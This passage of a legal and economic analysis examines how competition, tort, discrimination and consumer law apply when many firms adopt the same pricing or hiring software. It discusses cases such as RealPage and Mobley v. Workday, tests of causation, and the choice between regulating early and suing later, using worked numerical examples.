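European law has a similar requirement, but its courts can infer coordination from a firm's silence. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a booking system used by some 30 Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that national courts could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part in the coordination, unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported the cap to the authorities or otherwise rebutted the presumption. A supplier runs a risk under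 this rule if it announces a pricing policy to all its users, but perhaps not if it quietly changes its program, because the users may not know about the change.

### Does the court need proof of harm?

US courts condemn price fixing and a few other kinds of agreement outright ("per se") because experience shows they nearly always harm competition. Courts judge most other restraints under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show substantial harm to competition in a defined market. The defendant can then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can reply that a less harmful arrangement would achieve the same benefit.

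Whether the adoption rate matters depends on whether the court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason. Under the per se rule, two landlords who each own 1% of a city's rental housing would break the law by agreeing to charge the rents a program recommends, and nobody would have to measure what their tenants lost. Under the rule of reason, the same landlords would probably win because they are too small to affect rents across the city.

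Judges have disagreed about whether to assess shared pricing software under the rule of reason or treat it as illegal per se. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee let the renters' main case proceed under the rule of reason in its December 2023 opinion *In re RealPage*. A year later, a judge in Washington state treated a similar alleged scheme involving RealPage's competitor Yardi as illegal per se, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yardi Systems Loses Bid to Toss Algorithm Price-Fixing Suit* (2024). In New Jersey, the defendants disputed the per se label only in a footnote, so Judge Arleo did not consider their objection, which makes that ruling weak support for the per se approach.

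Plaintiffs rarely win under the rule of reason. Law professor Michael Carrier examined 222 US decisions from 1999 to 2009 and found that 97% ended because the plaintiff could not show harm to competition. This first step is harder when the harm depends on wide adoption. Even with years of rent data from thousands of buildings, Calder-Wang and Kim found only a small increase. A tenant who sued when only a few landlords used the software would have to show an even smaller one.

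### Whose effects count?

Suppose a city has 100,000 apartments and twenty landlords each own 4% of them. They all use the same pricing program, so it covers 80% of the market. Assume that the program raises its users' rents by 50 cents a month for every percentage point of the market it covers, and that the landlords never agreed with one another to use it.

| Landlords using the program | Share of apartments | Extra rent per apartment per month | Total extra rent per month |
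|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $2 | $8,000 |
| 5 | 20% | $10 | $200,000 |
| 10 | 40% | $20 | $800,000 |
| 19 | 76% | $38 | $2,888,000 |
| 20 | 80% | $40 | $3,200,000 |

A court could calculate one landlord's contribution in several ways. If it treats that landlord as the program's only user, the contribution is $8,000 a month. Twenty separate cases decided that way would account for only $160,000, or 5% of what tenants overpay. If the court instead assumes the other nineteen landlords keep using the program, one landlord's departure would save tenants $312,000 a month. Twenty such findings would add up to $6.24 million, almost twice the real total, because each extra user also raises the rents the others charge.

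In *Gibson*, the Ninth Circuit relied on an earlier ruling that courts cannot add separate agreements together unless each has a discrete effect on competition. A licence in this example makes a difference of $8,000 if nobody else uses the program and $312,000 if everybody else does, so whether it has a discrete effect depends on which case it is compared with. The court did not have to choose between these comparisons, because it found that the hotels' licences did not restrain competition at all.

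#### The European cumulative-effect test

EU competition law considers the combined effect of similar contracts. The leading case concerned Stergios Delimitis, who ran a pub in Frankfurt under a lease that required him to buy beer from the brewery Henninger Bräu. After a dispute over money, he argued that the contract was void under European competition law. One such contract can have little effect on a national beer market, but if most pubs have one, a new brewery will have trouble finding anywhere to sell.

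The Court of Justice set out a two-step test in 1991. A court first considers whether all the similar contracts in the market, together with the market's other features, make it hard for competitors to enter or grow. If so, the court considers whether the brewery's own contracts contribute significantly to that result, which depends on the market position of the parties and on how long the contracts last. If the brewery's contribution is insignificant, its contracts escape the prohibition even if the market as a whole is closed.

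The European Commission's 2014 notice on agreements of minor importance, known as the de minimis notice, gives approximate figures for both steps. A cumulative effect of this kind is unlikely if similar contracts cover less than 30% of the market. If one exists, a supplier or distributor with a market share of 5% or less generally does not contribute significantly to it.

If a regulator applied these figures to the landlords one at a time, all twenty would escape liability. Their licences cover 80% of the market, far more than 30%, but each landlord has only 4%, which is below the 5% threshold. If thirteen landlords with 6% each used the program instead, it would cover 78% of apartments and do slightly less harm, yet each landlord would exceed the threshold. The threshold protects small firms from liability for a problem they barely affect, but when the harm comes from many small firms using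 one tool, it can protect all of them.

The notice would not help landlords who had agreed on rents, because it does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition. It describes how the Commission expects to enforce the law and does not bind national courts. The greater difficulty is that the *Delimitis* test concerns contracts that shut competitors out, but a landlord who licenses a pricing program does not stop anyone else from renting out apartments. To use the test against high rents, a court would have to extend it from exclusion to pricing.

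#### American precedents

The US Supreme Court has also considered the combined effect of several firms' conduct when it shut out competitors. In the early 1950s, four companies dominated the business of showing short advertising films in cinemas, and each signed cinemas to exclusive contracts. Motion Picture Advertising Service had such contracts with about 40% of the cinemas in its area, and the four companies together had them with about 75% of those available nationwide. In 1953 the Court upheld an order by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) limiting the company's exclusive contracts to one year. It took the combined figure into account and did not require proof that the four companies had agreed to act together.

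The legal scholars Scott Hemphill and Tim Wu built on such cases in *Parallel Exclusion* (2013). They argue that courts worry too much about rivals who charge similar prices and too little about rivals who separately block the same newcomers. High prices attract new competitors, who may bring prices down again unless the existing firms keep them out. Exclusion is also easier to remedy, because a court can usually stop it by striking out a contract term but cannot easily order a firm to charge a competitive price. Hemphill and Wu therefore want courts to assess the combined effect of parallel exclusion even where the firms have not agreed to act together.

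Hemphill and Wu's argument would apply directly if dominant software suppliers each tied landlords to long exclusive contracts that kept out a rival program. It gives less support to a case about high rents alone, since they treat exclusion as the more serious problem, partly because it is easier to forbid. The firms in the 1953 case were also much larger than the twenty landlords, so the case doesn't establish what a court should do with a firm that controls only 4% of the market.

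### The FTC's wider power and the Ethyl case

The 1953 order rested on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". Section 5 reaches some conduct that the Sherman Act does not, and it does not always require an agreement. Only the FTC can enforce it, so tenants cannot use it to sue for their losses.

The FTC tried to use this power against parallel pricing by Ethyl, Du Pont and the two other companies that made lead additives for petrol. Some or all of the four announced price rises well in advance, quoted prices that included delivery and promised customers that nobody else would get a better deal. Each practice made it easier for the companies to follow one another's prices and less attractive to discount. The FTC found that together the practices weakened competition, although it had not found an agreement.

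A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1984, in a case usually called Ethyl. It ruled that when companies adopt such practices independently, the FTC must show some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. The companies had plausible reasons for the practices, such as customers liking advance notice. Ethyl had also begun some of them when it had no rivals to coordinate with.

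Companies usually have a legitimate reason to use pricing software. A landlord, for example, can say that it follows demand better than a manager does. Under the *Ethyl* ruling, the FTC would then need evidence of an anticompetitive purpose. Such evidence might include, as in New Jersey's allegations, a program designed to resist rent cuts or a supplier that punishes users who depart from its recommendations. An ordinary forecasting program that happens to raise rents when everyone uses it would probably be safe.

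### Can the supplier be held to account?

The software company is often an easier target than its users. It knows who uses the program and what data the program uses, and it can change the recommendations for all twenty landlords at once, while each landlord controls only its own 4%.

Under section 1, though, the supplier's liability usually depends on what its users did. The supplier can be the hub of a price-fixing conspiracy, but the plaintiff has to show that the users agreed with each other. If they did not, the plaintiff has to challenge their separate licences, and that claim failed in *Gibson*.

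The *Delimitis* test fits the supplier better. A typical pub has a tiny share of the beer market, so the Court of Justice looked at all of its brewery's contracts. A court that did the same with the software company would count its twenty licences together and find that they cover 80% of apartments. The company could not rely on the 5% line either, because under the notice each party's market share matters, and the supplier would have far more than 5% of the market for pricing software. The court would still need to accept that the cumulative-effect test covers high rents as well as exclusion.

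Plaintiffs can also sue under monopoly law, which does not require an agreement among landlords. The federal complaint alleged that RealPage had about 80% of the market for apartment pricing software. Section 2 of the Sherman Act does not forbid a large share, so the plaintiffs had to allege that RealPage kept it by improper means. They argued that the private data RealPage had collected from landlords gave it an advantage that honest competitors could not match.

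A successful monopoly case could reduce rents even though it concerns the market for software, not apartments. If half of the twenty landlords moved to a competing program that did not coordinate with the first, each program would cover 40% of apartments. The extra rent would fall from $40 to $20 a month, and the total from $3.2 million to $1.6 million. Rents would not fall this way if the two programs learned to raise prices together. A case would also fail if the supplier had won its customers with a better product, however many landlords it served.

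### Market investigations without a wrongdoer

The United Kingdom has a procedure that avoids most of these difficulties. The Enterprise Act 2002 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigate a whole market and decide whether any feature of it, or combination of features, harms competition. The feature may be the conduct of one firm or of many. The CMA can impose remedies without finding an agreement or any breach of the law, and these range from changes to contracts to the sale of parts of a business. In 2009, the CMA's predecessor used this power to require the airport operator BAA to sell three airports, including Gatwick and Stansted, without finding that BAA had broken the law.

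In the example, the CMA could treat the widespread use of one pricing program as a single feature of the rental market. It would not have to decide whether each landlord caused $8,000 or $312,000 of harm, and a small share would not exempt any landlord. It could also direct a remedy at the supplier. Because the procedure does not accuse anyone of an offence, it suits cases where every firm made a reasonable decision but the combined result is bad.

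A market investigation still depends on evidence of harm, because the CMA must show that the feature probably makes competition worse. It normally has 18 months to report, which can be extended by six. With only five landlords using the program, the CMA would have to detect harm of $200,000 a month, a sixteenth of the eventual total. If it waited until all twenty used the program, the harm would be easier to find, but tenants would lose at least $57.6 million during an 18-month investigation. They would get none of it back, because a market investigation does not award compensation.

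### Is existing law enough?

Sethi argued in 2026 that existing law already reaches algorithmic tacit collusion. The recent US rulings support that view for cases in which rivals feed private data into a shared program. The judges in Atlantic City's and New Jersey's cases were willing to infer an agreement from the way rivals did this, without evidence of a secret meeting. If other courts follow them, many of the shared pricing algorithms now in use could fall within section 1.

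In a 2018 article on self-teaching pricing programs, Harrington argued that existing law is inadequate because an unlawful agreement requires some mutual understanding between firms. A manager who installs a program that later learns to punish price cuts has not communicated with a competitor and may not even know what the program has learned. Customers pay collusive prices even though nobody has broken the law. Harrington proposed making some kinds of pricing program illegal in themselves. Investigators could detect these programs by feeding them invented market data and watching how they respond.

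The disagreement partly depends on what counts as proof of an agreement. The more readily judges infer one from the design of software, the less need there is for a new prohibition. But if they inferred one even from Harrington's self-teaching programs, they would be condemning firms for responding to one another's prices, and would again face Turner's objection that no court can order firms to ignore their rivals. Harrington's proposal tries to avoid that objection by forbidding particular programs, which a firm can stop using.

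Critics of a broader antitrust law worry about the harm from mistaken rulings. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), the judge and scholar Frank Easterbrook argued that it is worse to condemn a useful practice than to tolerate a harmful one. High prices attract competitors who eventually bring them down, but a mistaken precedent can deprive everyone of a useful practice for decades. Pricing software can be useful too. For example, it helped landlords cut rents faster in the 2009 recession.

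The argument is weaker in markets that competitors cannot enter quickly. New apartments take years to build, and a landlord who might have undercut the others may adopt the program instead. Easterbrook also compared the harm of wrongly condemning a practice with the harm of wrongly allowing it, and here both change as adoption spreads. Suppose the program in the example also fills empty apartments sooner, a benefit worth $10 a month to each tenant whose landlord uses it. If two landlords use it, each of their tenants pays $4 more in rent and gains $6 overall, but if all twenty use it, each tenant pays $40 more and loses $30 overall. A court would be right to allow the program in a case about the first two landlords, but unless the precedent depended on the adoption rate, it would also protect the program once all twenty used it.

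## Checking whether liability, discrimination and consumer law reach the harm

Competition law would do little to help a job applicant whom every employer rejects, but the applicant might sue for negligence or discrimination. A consumer agency might act for tenants who overpay. Judges and lawmakers developed these laws mainly for cases where one firm's conduct injures someone, so they do not easily fit injuries that many firms cause together.

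### Causation when no single firm makes a difference

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant acted carelessly and that the carelessness caused the loss. Courts usually decide causation with the "but for" test, which asks whether the loss would still have happened if the defendant had behaved properly. If so, the defendant did not cause it.

Suppose a market has 100 equal firms, and a shared program does no harm until 60 of them use it, after which it does $100 million of harm a year, however many more join. If exactly 60 firms use it, each is a but-for cause of the entire $100 million, because the harm would stop if any one of them stopped using it. Once a 61st firm joins, the harm would continue if any one firm left, so none of the 61 is a but-for cause. When all 100 use the program, 41 would have to leave before the harm stopped, so no firm is liable under the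 but-for test.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed a test in 1959 that avoids this result, and Richard Wright later refined it. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the harm. Each of the 100 firms is a cause because it and any 59 others are enough to produce the harm, but those 59 alone are not.

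The UK Supreme Court used similar reasoning in a 2021 case about insurance for Covid-19 losses. It imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough, and considered each person's effort a cause. However, the court was interpreting insurance contracts, not deciding a negligence claim. In the United States, the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, which many courts follow, also treats each member of such a group as a cause, but it exempts anyone whose contribution is trivial. If a court considered each of 100 firms' contributions trivial, all 100 would again avoid liability.

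Some courts ask instead whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. They have used this test when two fires merged and either alone would have destroyed the claimant's property. The test sets no minimum share of fault. In 1997 the California Supreme Court upheld a judgment against an asbestos manufacturer that the jury had found only 1.2% at fault, so a 1% share is not necessarily too small. But each exposure to asbestos adds to a person's risk of cancer, while in this example the hundredth firm adds nothing to the harm the other 99 already cause.

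A court that finds 100 causes must also decide how much each firm pays. One possible answer comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a 1980 California case about DES, a drug that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer years later. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and the daughters could not find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed them to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

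| Test | If 60 firms use the program | If 100 firms use it |
|---|---|---|
| But for | Each firm caused all the harm | No firm caused any |
| Necessary element of a sufficient set | Each firm is a cause | Each firm is a cause |
| Substantial factor | Depends on whether one firm in 60 is substantial | Depends on whether one firm in 100 is substantial |
| Market share | Each firm pays $1.67 million | Each firm pays $1 million |

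Market-share liability gives courts a clear way to divide damages among firms, but it addresses a different problem. In *Sindell*, one company had made the DES pills that injured each daughter, and nobody knew which company it was. Here, everybody may know which firms used the program, but no single firm caused the harm. A court would have to extend a doctrine that several states have refused to adopt even for DES.

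The claimant must also prove carelessness, which is hard if the firm bought a popular program that worked well for it. And courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as higher rents, lost wages and falling share prices, where nobody has suffered physical injury or damage to property. Negligence law would therefore not cover most of this harm even if courts settled the question of causation.

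### Ten employers who all pass

Under US employment law, an applicant can challenge a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group without proving carelessness or intent. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains how these "disparate impact" claims work under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The claimant first shows that the practice has disproportionate results, such as hiring more men than women. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, it can still be liable if it refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs.

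Federal guidelines from 1978 give a rule of thumb for the first step. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose everyone applies to the same ten employers, and each employer uses a tool that selects 50% of applicants from group A and 42.5% from group B. The ratio is 0.85, so every employer passes.

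| Employers sharing one tool | Group A applicants rejected by all ten, per 100,000 | Group B applicants rejected by all ten, per 100,000 | Difference | Group B's rate divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 395 | 297 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1,563 | 3,614 | 2,051 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 12,500 | 19,011 | 6,511 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 57,500 | 7,500 | 1.15 |

If the ten employers use independent tools, about 0.1% of group A and 0.4% of group B are rejected by all ten. If they share one tool, those shares rise to 50% and 57.5%. Each employer's own rejection rates are the same in both cases, so an official who checks employers one by one will find no difference. Real tools fall somewhere in between, since different hiring models often make similar mistakes.

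Combining the employers' figures does not necessarily help. As more of them share the tool, the number of extra people shut out in group B rises 25-fold, but the ratio between the groups' rejection rates falls from 4.0 to 1.15. An official who looked only at that ratio would conclude that sharing had made the market fairer. The four-fifths rule would not detect the change either. When all ten share the tool, 50% of group A and 42.5% of group B get at least one employer's approval, which is again a ratio of 0.85.

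If the supplier then corrected the tool so that it selected 50% of both groups, the discrimination would be gone, but all ten employers would still reject the same half of each group. Discrimination law protects people from being treated worse than another group, so it would not help these applicants.

Wide adoption may also make discrimination harder to challenge. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* notes that as AI becomes ubiquitous, claimants may struggle to argue that an employer could meet its needs without AI. They could still propose a less discriminatory AI tool, but they would need enough access to the existing tool to show what to change.

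### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, has sued Workday rather than the employers. Companies use Workday's platform to collect and screen job applications. Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using it and was rejected every time. He allegedly received one rejection less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools incorporated pymetrics, whose models Bommasani and colleagues studied.

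Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, so laws about employers did not apply to it. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Workday's customers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates.

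Judge Rita Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it unknowingly. Because the employers did not intend to discriminate, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor is their agent. If it is, the vendor could be held liable. Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination failed, but the case continues on disparate impact.

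A claimant who sues the supplier can also combine evidence from many employers. Suppose each of the ten employers receives 200 applicants from each group, all different people, and the shared tool selects 100 from group A and 85 from group B. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time, so one employer's figures are weak evidence. Across all ten, the tool selects 1,000 from group A and 850 from group B, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about twice in a million. Courts accept such statistical evidence even where the four-fifths rule is satisfied.

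In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed Mobley to bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen these applicants. Lin considered the policy's effect on older applicants "susceptible to common proof" regardless of how much weight each employer gave to the system's recommendations (quoted in MLex, *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status*, 2025).

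The case has since grown, although no court has decided whether the tools discriminate:

- In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they cannot, as HR Dive (2026) reported.
- In June, she allowed claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also let a claim proceed that the software used gaps in employment history as a sign of disability.
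- In September, the plaintiffs asked to bring their claims as a class action. They cited testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting platform in 2024, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).
- On 10 November, Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

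In its latest arguments, Workday mostly disputes that the applicants faced a shared tool, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decided whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that the tools scored most of the people who joined the case.

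The plaintiffs' statements describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled at least one of these features and nearly 500 that had not. If these counts are right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the AI at issue. Workday says both groups responded in the same way, with rejection or silence. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports from court filings that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's software, but that figure does not show how many of those decisions involved AI. Counting Workday's customers would greatly overstate adoption, just as counting licences overstates the adoption of pricing software when managers ignore its advice.

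### Federal enforcement

The private lawsuit matters more because the federal government has withdrawn from disparate impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment laws, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* also notes that the EEOC's guidance on measuring the effects of hiring algorithms has been deleted. Later in 2025, the EEOC moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

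Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. States can also enforce their own laws. But private claimants, unlike an agency, cannot demand records from several competing vendors before filing a case.

The theory's constitutionality is also uncertain. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for mostly white firefighters after a city threw out promotion exam results because of racial disparities. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* explains that the ruling left doubt about whether disparate-impact law might itself require unconstitutional discrimination, and that the Court's later decision against race-conscious university admissions deepened that doubt.

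### The FTC's unfairness test

The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair to consumers, a power separate from the one it used in its *Ethyl* case. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Small injuries to many people can add up to a substantial injury. The pest-control company Orkin raised the annual fees of about 207,000 customers whose contracts had promised a fixed price, and collected more than $7 million. That was about $34 each, but in 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the practice was unfair.

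Orkin's decision alone caused its customers' losses. In the earlier example, twenty landlords each own 4% of a city's 100,000 apartments and use a program that raises rents by $40 a month when all of them use it. One landlord's 4,000 tenants together overpay by $1.92 million a year. If only that landlord used the program, its tenants would each overpay by $2 a month, or $96,000 a year in total. The landlord could argue that its own choice caused only the smaller amount. The FTC could reply that the landlord itself charges its tenants the full $40, and that the Act does not require it to be the only cause. That reply would not work against an investment fund whose sales barely moved a price before others sold too.

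The rest of the test also depends on adoption. When one landlord uses the program, tenants can avoid the higher rent by choosing among the other 96% of apartments, but when all twenty use it, only 20% are left. The balance of benefits and harm can also shift, as it did in the example where the program filled apartments sooner. The FTC would therefore have a weak case at low adoption and a much stronger one near saturation. It could act earlier by showing that harm is "likely", but it would need good evidence that adoption will spread.

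The supplier is again an easier target, because its program accounts for the whole $3.2 million a month. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company responsible for injuries from cheques written by fraudsters, because its software had let them create the cheques without proving that the bank account was theirs. The FTC can also make a rule for a whole industry if it has reason to believe that an unfair practice is prevalent, and it would not then have to prove each landlord's contribution. The test fits hiring less well, since it protects consumers and a job applicant isn't buying anything from the employer.

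### Proving harm to a group

The law review article *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* discusses injuries that look minor individually but accumulate. A court that examines each claim separately may dismiss all of them. A class action can show the court the combined harm and spread the cost of experts, which might otherwise exceed what any one claimant could win.

Shared software makes it easier for people to sue as a group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together, partly because thousands of managers had made separate decisions about pay and promotion. If one program had made those decisions, the women could have argued that they all faced the same practice. Workday is trying to make its case resemble *Wal-Mart* by emphasizing separate features and settings.

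A group can also prove harm that no member can prove alone. Suppose a biased tool rejects 575 out of 1,000 qualified applicants, and a fair one would have rejected 500. The bias deprived 75 people of an opportunity, but nobody can identify them, because another fair tool might have rejected a different 500. Each of the 575 has only a 13% chance of being among the 75, so each would lose an individual case that required showing that harm was more likely than not. As a group, they can prove that the tool caused 75 extra rejections.

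In 1984, the law professor David Rosenberg proposed dividing damages in such cases according to the probability of harm. If each lost opportunity was worth $10,000, the supplier would pay $750,000 and each of the 575 people would receive about $1,300. The supplier would pay for exactly the harm it caused, but 500 people who lost nothing because of the bias would receive money, and the other 75 would receive far less than they lost. Courts have been reluctant to adopt this approach without legislation. In *Wal-Mart*, the Supreme Court criticised "Trial by Formula", although it accepted statistical sampling in a 2016 case where each worker could have relied on the same sample in an individual suit.

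Class actions normally group the people who suffered harm, not the firms that caused it. If 100 firms contributed, combining a million claimants against one of them does not give that firm's use of the program a larger role in causing the harm. Aggregate litigation therefore works best against a common supplier. It helps much less when firms use different programs that happen to behave alike, because there may be no single defendant that caused the harm.

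### Objections from the adopters

A firm that adopted a program when nobody else used it may object to paying for harm that began only when others adopted it too. The firm did nothing harmful at first, could not stop its rivals, and may not know who they are. Suing the supplier avoids some of this unfairness, but creates another problem if the supplier must pay for how its customers chose to use the program. One option is to hold a firm responsible if it keeps using the program after learning of the combined harm. That is fairer to early adopters, but victims would not be compensated for what they lost before the firms found out.

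Another objection is that liability would discourage useful early adoption. Whether it does depends on how courts divide damages among users. In the earlier example of a 100-firm market, each user gains $0.3 million a year and n users cause n²/100 million dollars of harm. If a court could make any one of ten users pay for the entire $1 million of harm, cautious firms would refuse the program and the market would lose a net gain of $2 million. If the ten users share the damages equally, each pays $0.1 million and still gains $0.2 million, so early adoption continues.

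Splitting damages equally among users leaves adoption too high in this market. Each firm's share reaches its $0.3 million gain only when there are 30 users, and at that point the harm cancels all the gains. The best number of users is 15. To stop adoption at 15, a court would have to charge each firm for the harm its use adds to the harm from everyone else's. That comes to $0.29 million each, or $4.35 million in total, almost twice the $2.25 million that the victims lost. Compensation does not normally exceed the loss, so damages that repay the victims exactly will not hold adoption at the best level.

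These figures also depend on firms being able to predict their bills. A lawsuit may take years, and adoption can rise from 10 firms to 100 before it ends. The early adopter's equal share would then be $1 million a year, more than three times its gain. A firm that foresees this may decline to adopt the program even while it is doing more good than harm. Another may adopt it anyway, expecting to spend the profits or close down before anyone wins a judgment against it.

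## Deciding whether to regulate before the harm can be measured

A lawsuit or an investigation usually begins after the harm does. If a practice becomes harmful as it spreads, most firms may have adopted it by the time the case ends. A regulator who decides sooner has weaker evidence, and may ban a useful practice or let a harmful one become established.

### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

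In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether society should control a risk through lawsuits or regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firms responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

When harm depends on how widely a practice is adopted, a regulator tends to be better placed than any one firm to judge the risk, which favours regulation over lawsuits. For other harms, the reverse is often true, because a firm knows its own business better than an official does. A landlord knows how its own buildings use pricing software but not how many rivals use it, and an employer cannot tell whether other employers' models reject the same people. An agency that can demand records from all of them can find out. Lawsuits also depend on the defendant's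 ability to pay, which matters most in trading, where a small fund could help cause losses far larger than everything it owns. Many victims would never sue, since a rejected applicant may not know that a model made the decision.

Lawsuits cost less to run than regulation while few firms use a practice and it does little harm, because a regulator has to check harmless users too. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that using both methods is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators know too little about risks to set perfect rules, and the threat of a lawsuit deters a firm less when it might escape being sued or be unable to pay. An early rule is therefore no reason to protect firms that comply with it from lawsuits.

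*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, which spell out in advance what firms may not do, with standards such as "take reasonable care", whose meaning a court settles afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write but less to apply. Suppose a rule on pricing software costs $5 million to write and $10,000 per user to enforce, while a standard costs $500,000 to write and $100,000 per user to enforce, because each case needs expert evidence. With ten users, the rule costs $5.1 million in total and the standard $1.5 million. With 100 users, the rule costs $6 million and the standard $10.5 million. Lawmakers should therefore base the choice on how many users they expect, even if there are only a few today. Firms can also obey a rule more easily, because they can find out what it forbids before buying the software.

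### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Easterbrook's view that wrongly condemning a practice is worse than wrongly allowing it depends on competition limiting the harm from practices that are wrongly allowed. *The Easterbrook Theorem*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, points out that he expected the chance of high profits to attract competitors, but did not expect markets to correct themselves perfectly. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, replies that antitrust conservatives who use this reasoning systematically exaggerate the harm from too much enforcement and underestimate the harm from too little.

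New competitors help less if they buy the same software as everyone else, because each one then adds to the problem. They may help more in hiring, as Hedden and Raghavan expect.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that uncertainty is a reason to hesitate before doing something irreversible. Arrow and Fisher's example was building on unspoiled land. Their reasoning also applies to a practice that has a 20% chance of being harmful. If the practice is harmless, society gains $10 million a year, and if it is harmful, society loses $30 million a year, so the average gain is $2 million a year. The comparison covers two years and assumes that everyone will know after the first year whether the practice is harmful, whatever happens.

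If firms can drop the practice later, they should adopt it now. They gain $2 million on average in the first year and $8 million in the second, when they continue only if the practice is harmless. If they cannot drop it, adopting now gains $4 million over the two years, but waiting a year gains $8 million. Waiting is then better, even though the practice is worth having on average and nobody in the example is especially afraid of risk.

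Adoption usually becomes harder to reverse as it spreads, because firms dismiss the people who used to set prices or read applications. This is a reason to act while adoption is low. But bans can be hard to reverse too, for example if suppliers close down or the legislature rarely revisits its laws.

The precautionary principle is less precise about this trade-off. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid a practice until its supporters prove it safe, however unlikely the harm or large the benefits. Nobody can prove that wide adoption is safe before it happens, so those versions would forbid almost any shared AI. The reasoning of Arrow, Fisher and Henry would allow a shared system if harm were unlikely enough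 or firms could easily stop using it.

### Adoption can outrun the evidence

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few potential users remain. A standard way to model this S-shaped curve is to assume that the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. In the table, 5% of firms use the practice at the start, and the ratio doubles every six months. Harm is proportional to the square of the share of firms using the practice, as in the accelerating curve for the 100 firms.

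| Time | Adoption rate | Harm as a share of harm at saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1 year | 17% | 3% |
| 2 years | 46% | 21% |
| 3 years | 77% | 59% |
| 4 years | 93% | 87% |

If investigators cannot distinguish the harm from ordinary fluctuations until it reaches a tenth of its eventual size, they must wait until adoption is about 32%, some 19 months after the start. If they then need two years of data, adoption will be 88% when they publish. That would be quick compared with the German petrol stations, where the evidence took roughly two to six years to appear. Starting the study earlier would not help much, because there would be too little harm to detect.

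Waiting is safer when a practice spreads slowly. If the ratio of users to non-users doubled every two years instead, the same study would appear when 48% of firms had adopted the practice and the rest were still using their old methods. Adoption speeds differ this much in real markets. Most of the German stations that adopted pricing software seem to have done so within a few months in 2017. In Calder-Wang and Kim's data, such software had reached only a quarter of the buildings by 2019, after more than a decade.

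### Comparing the cost of a ban with the cost of waiting

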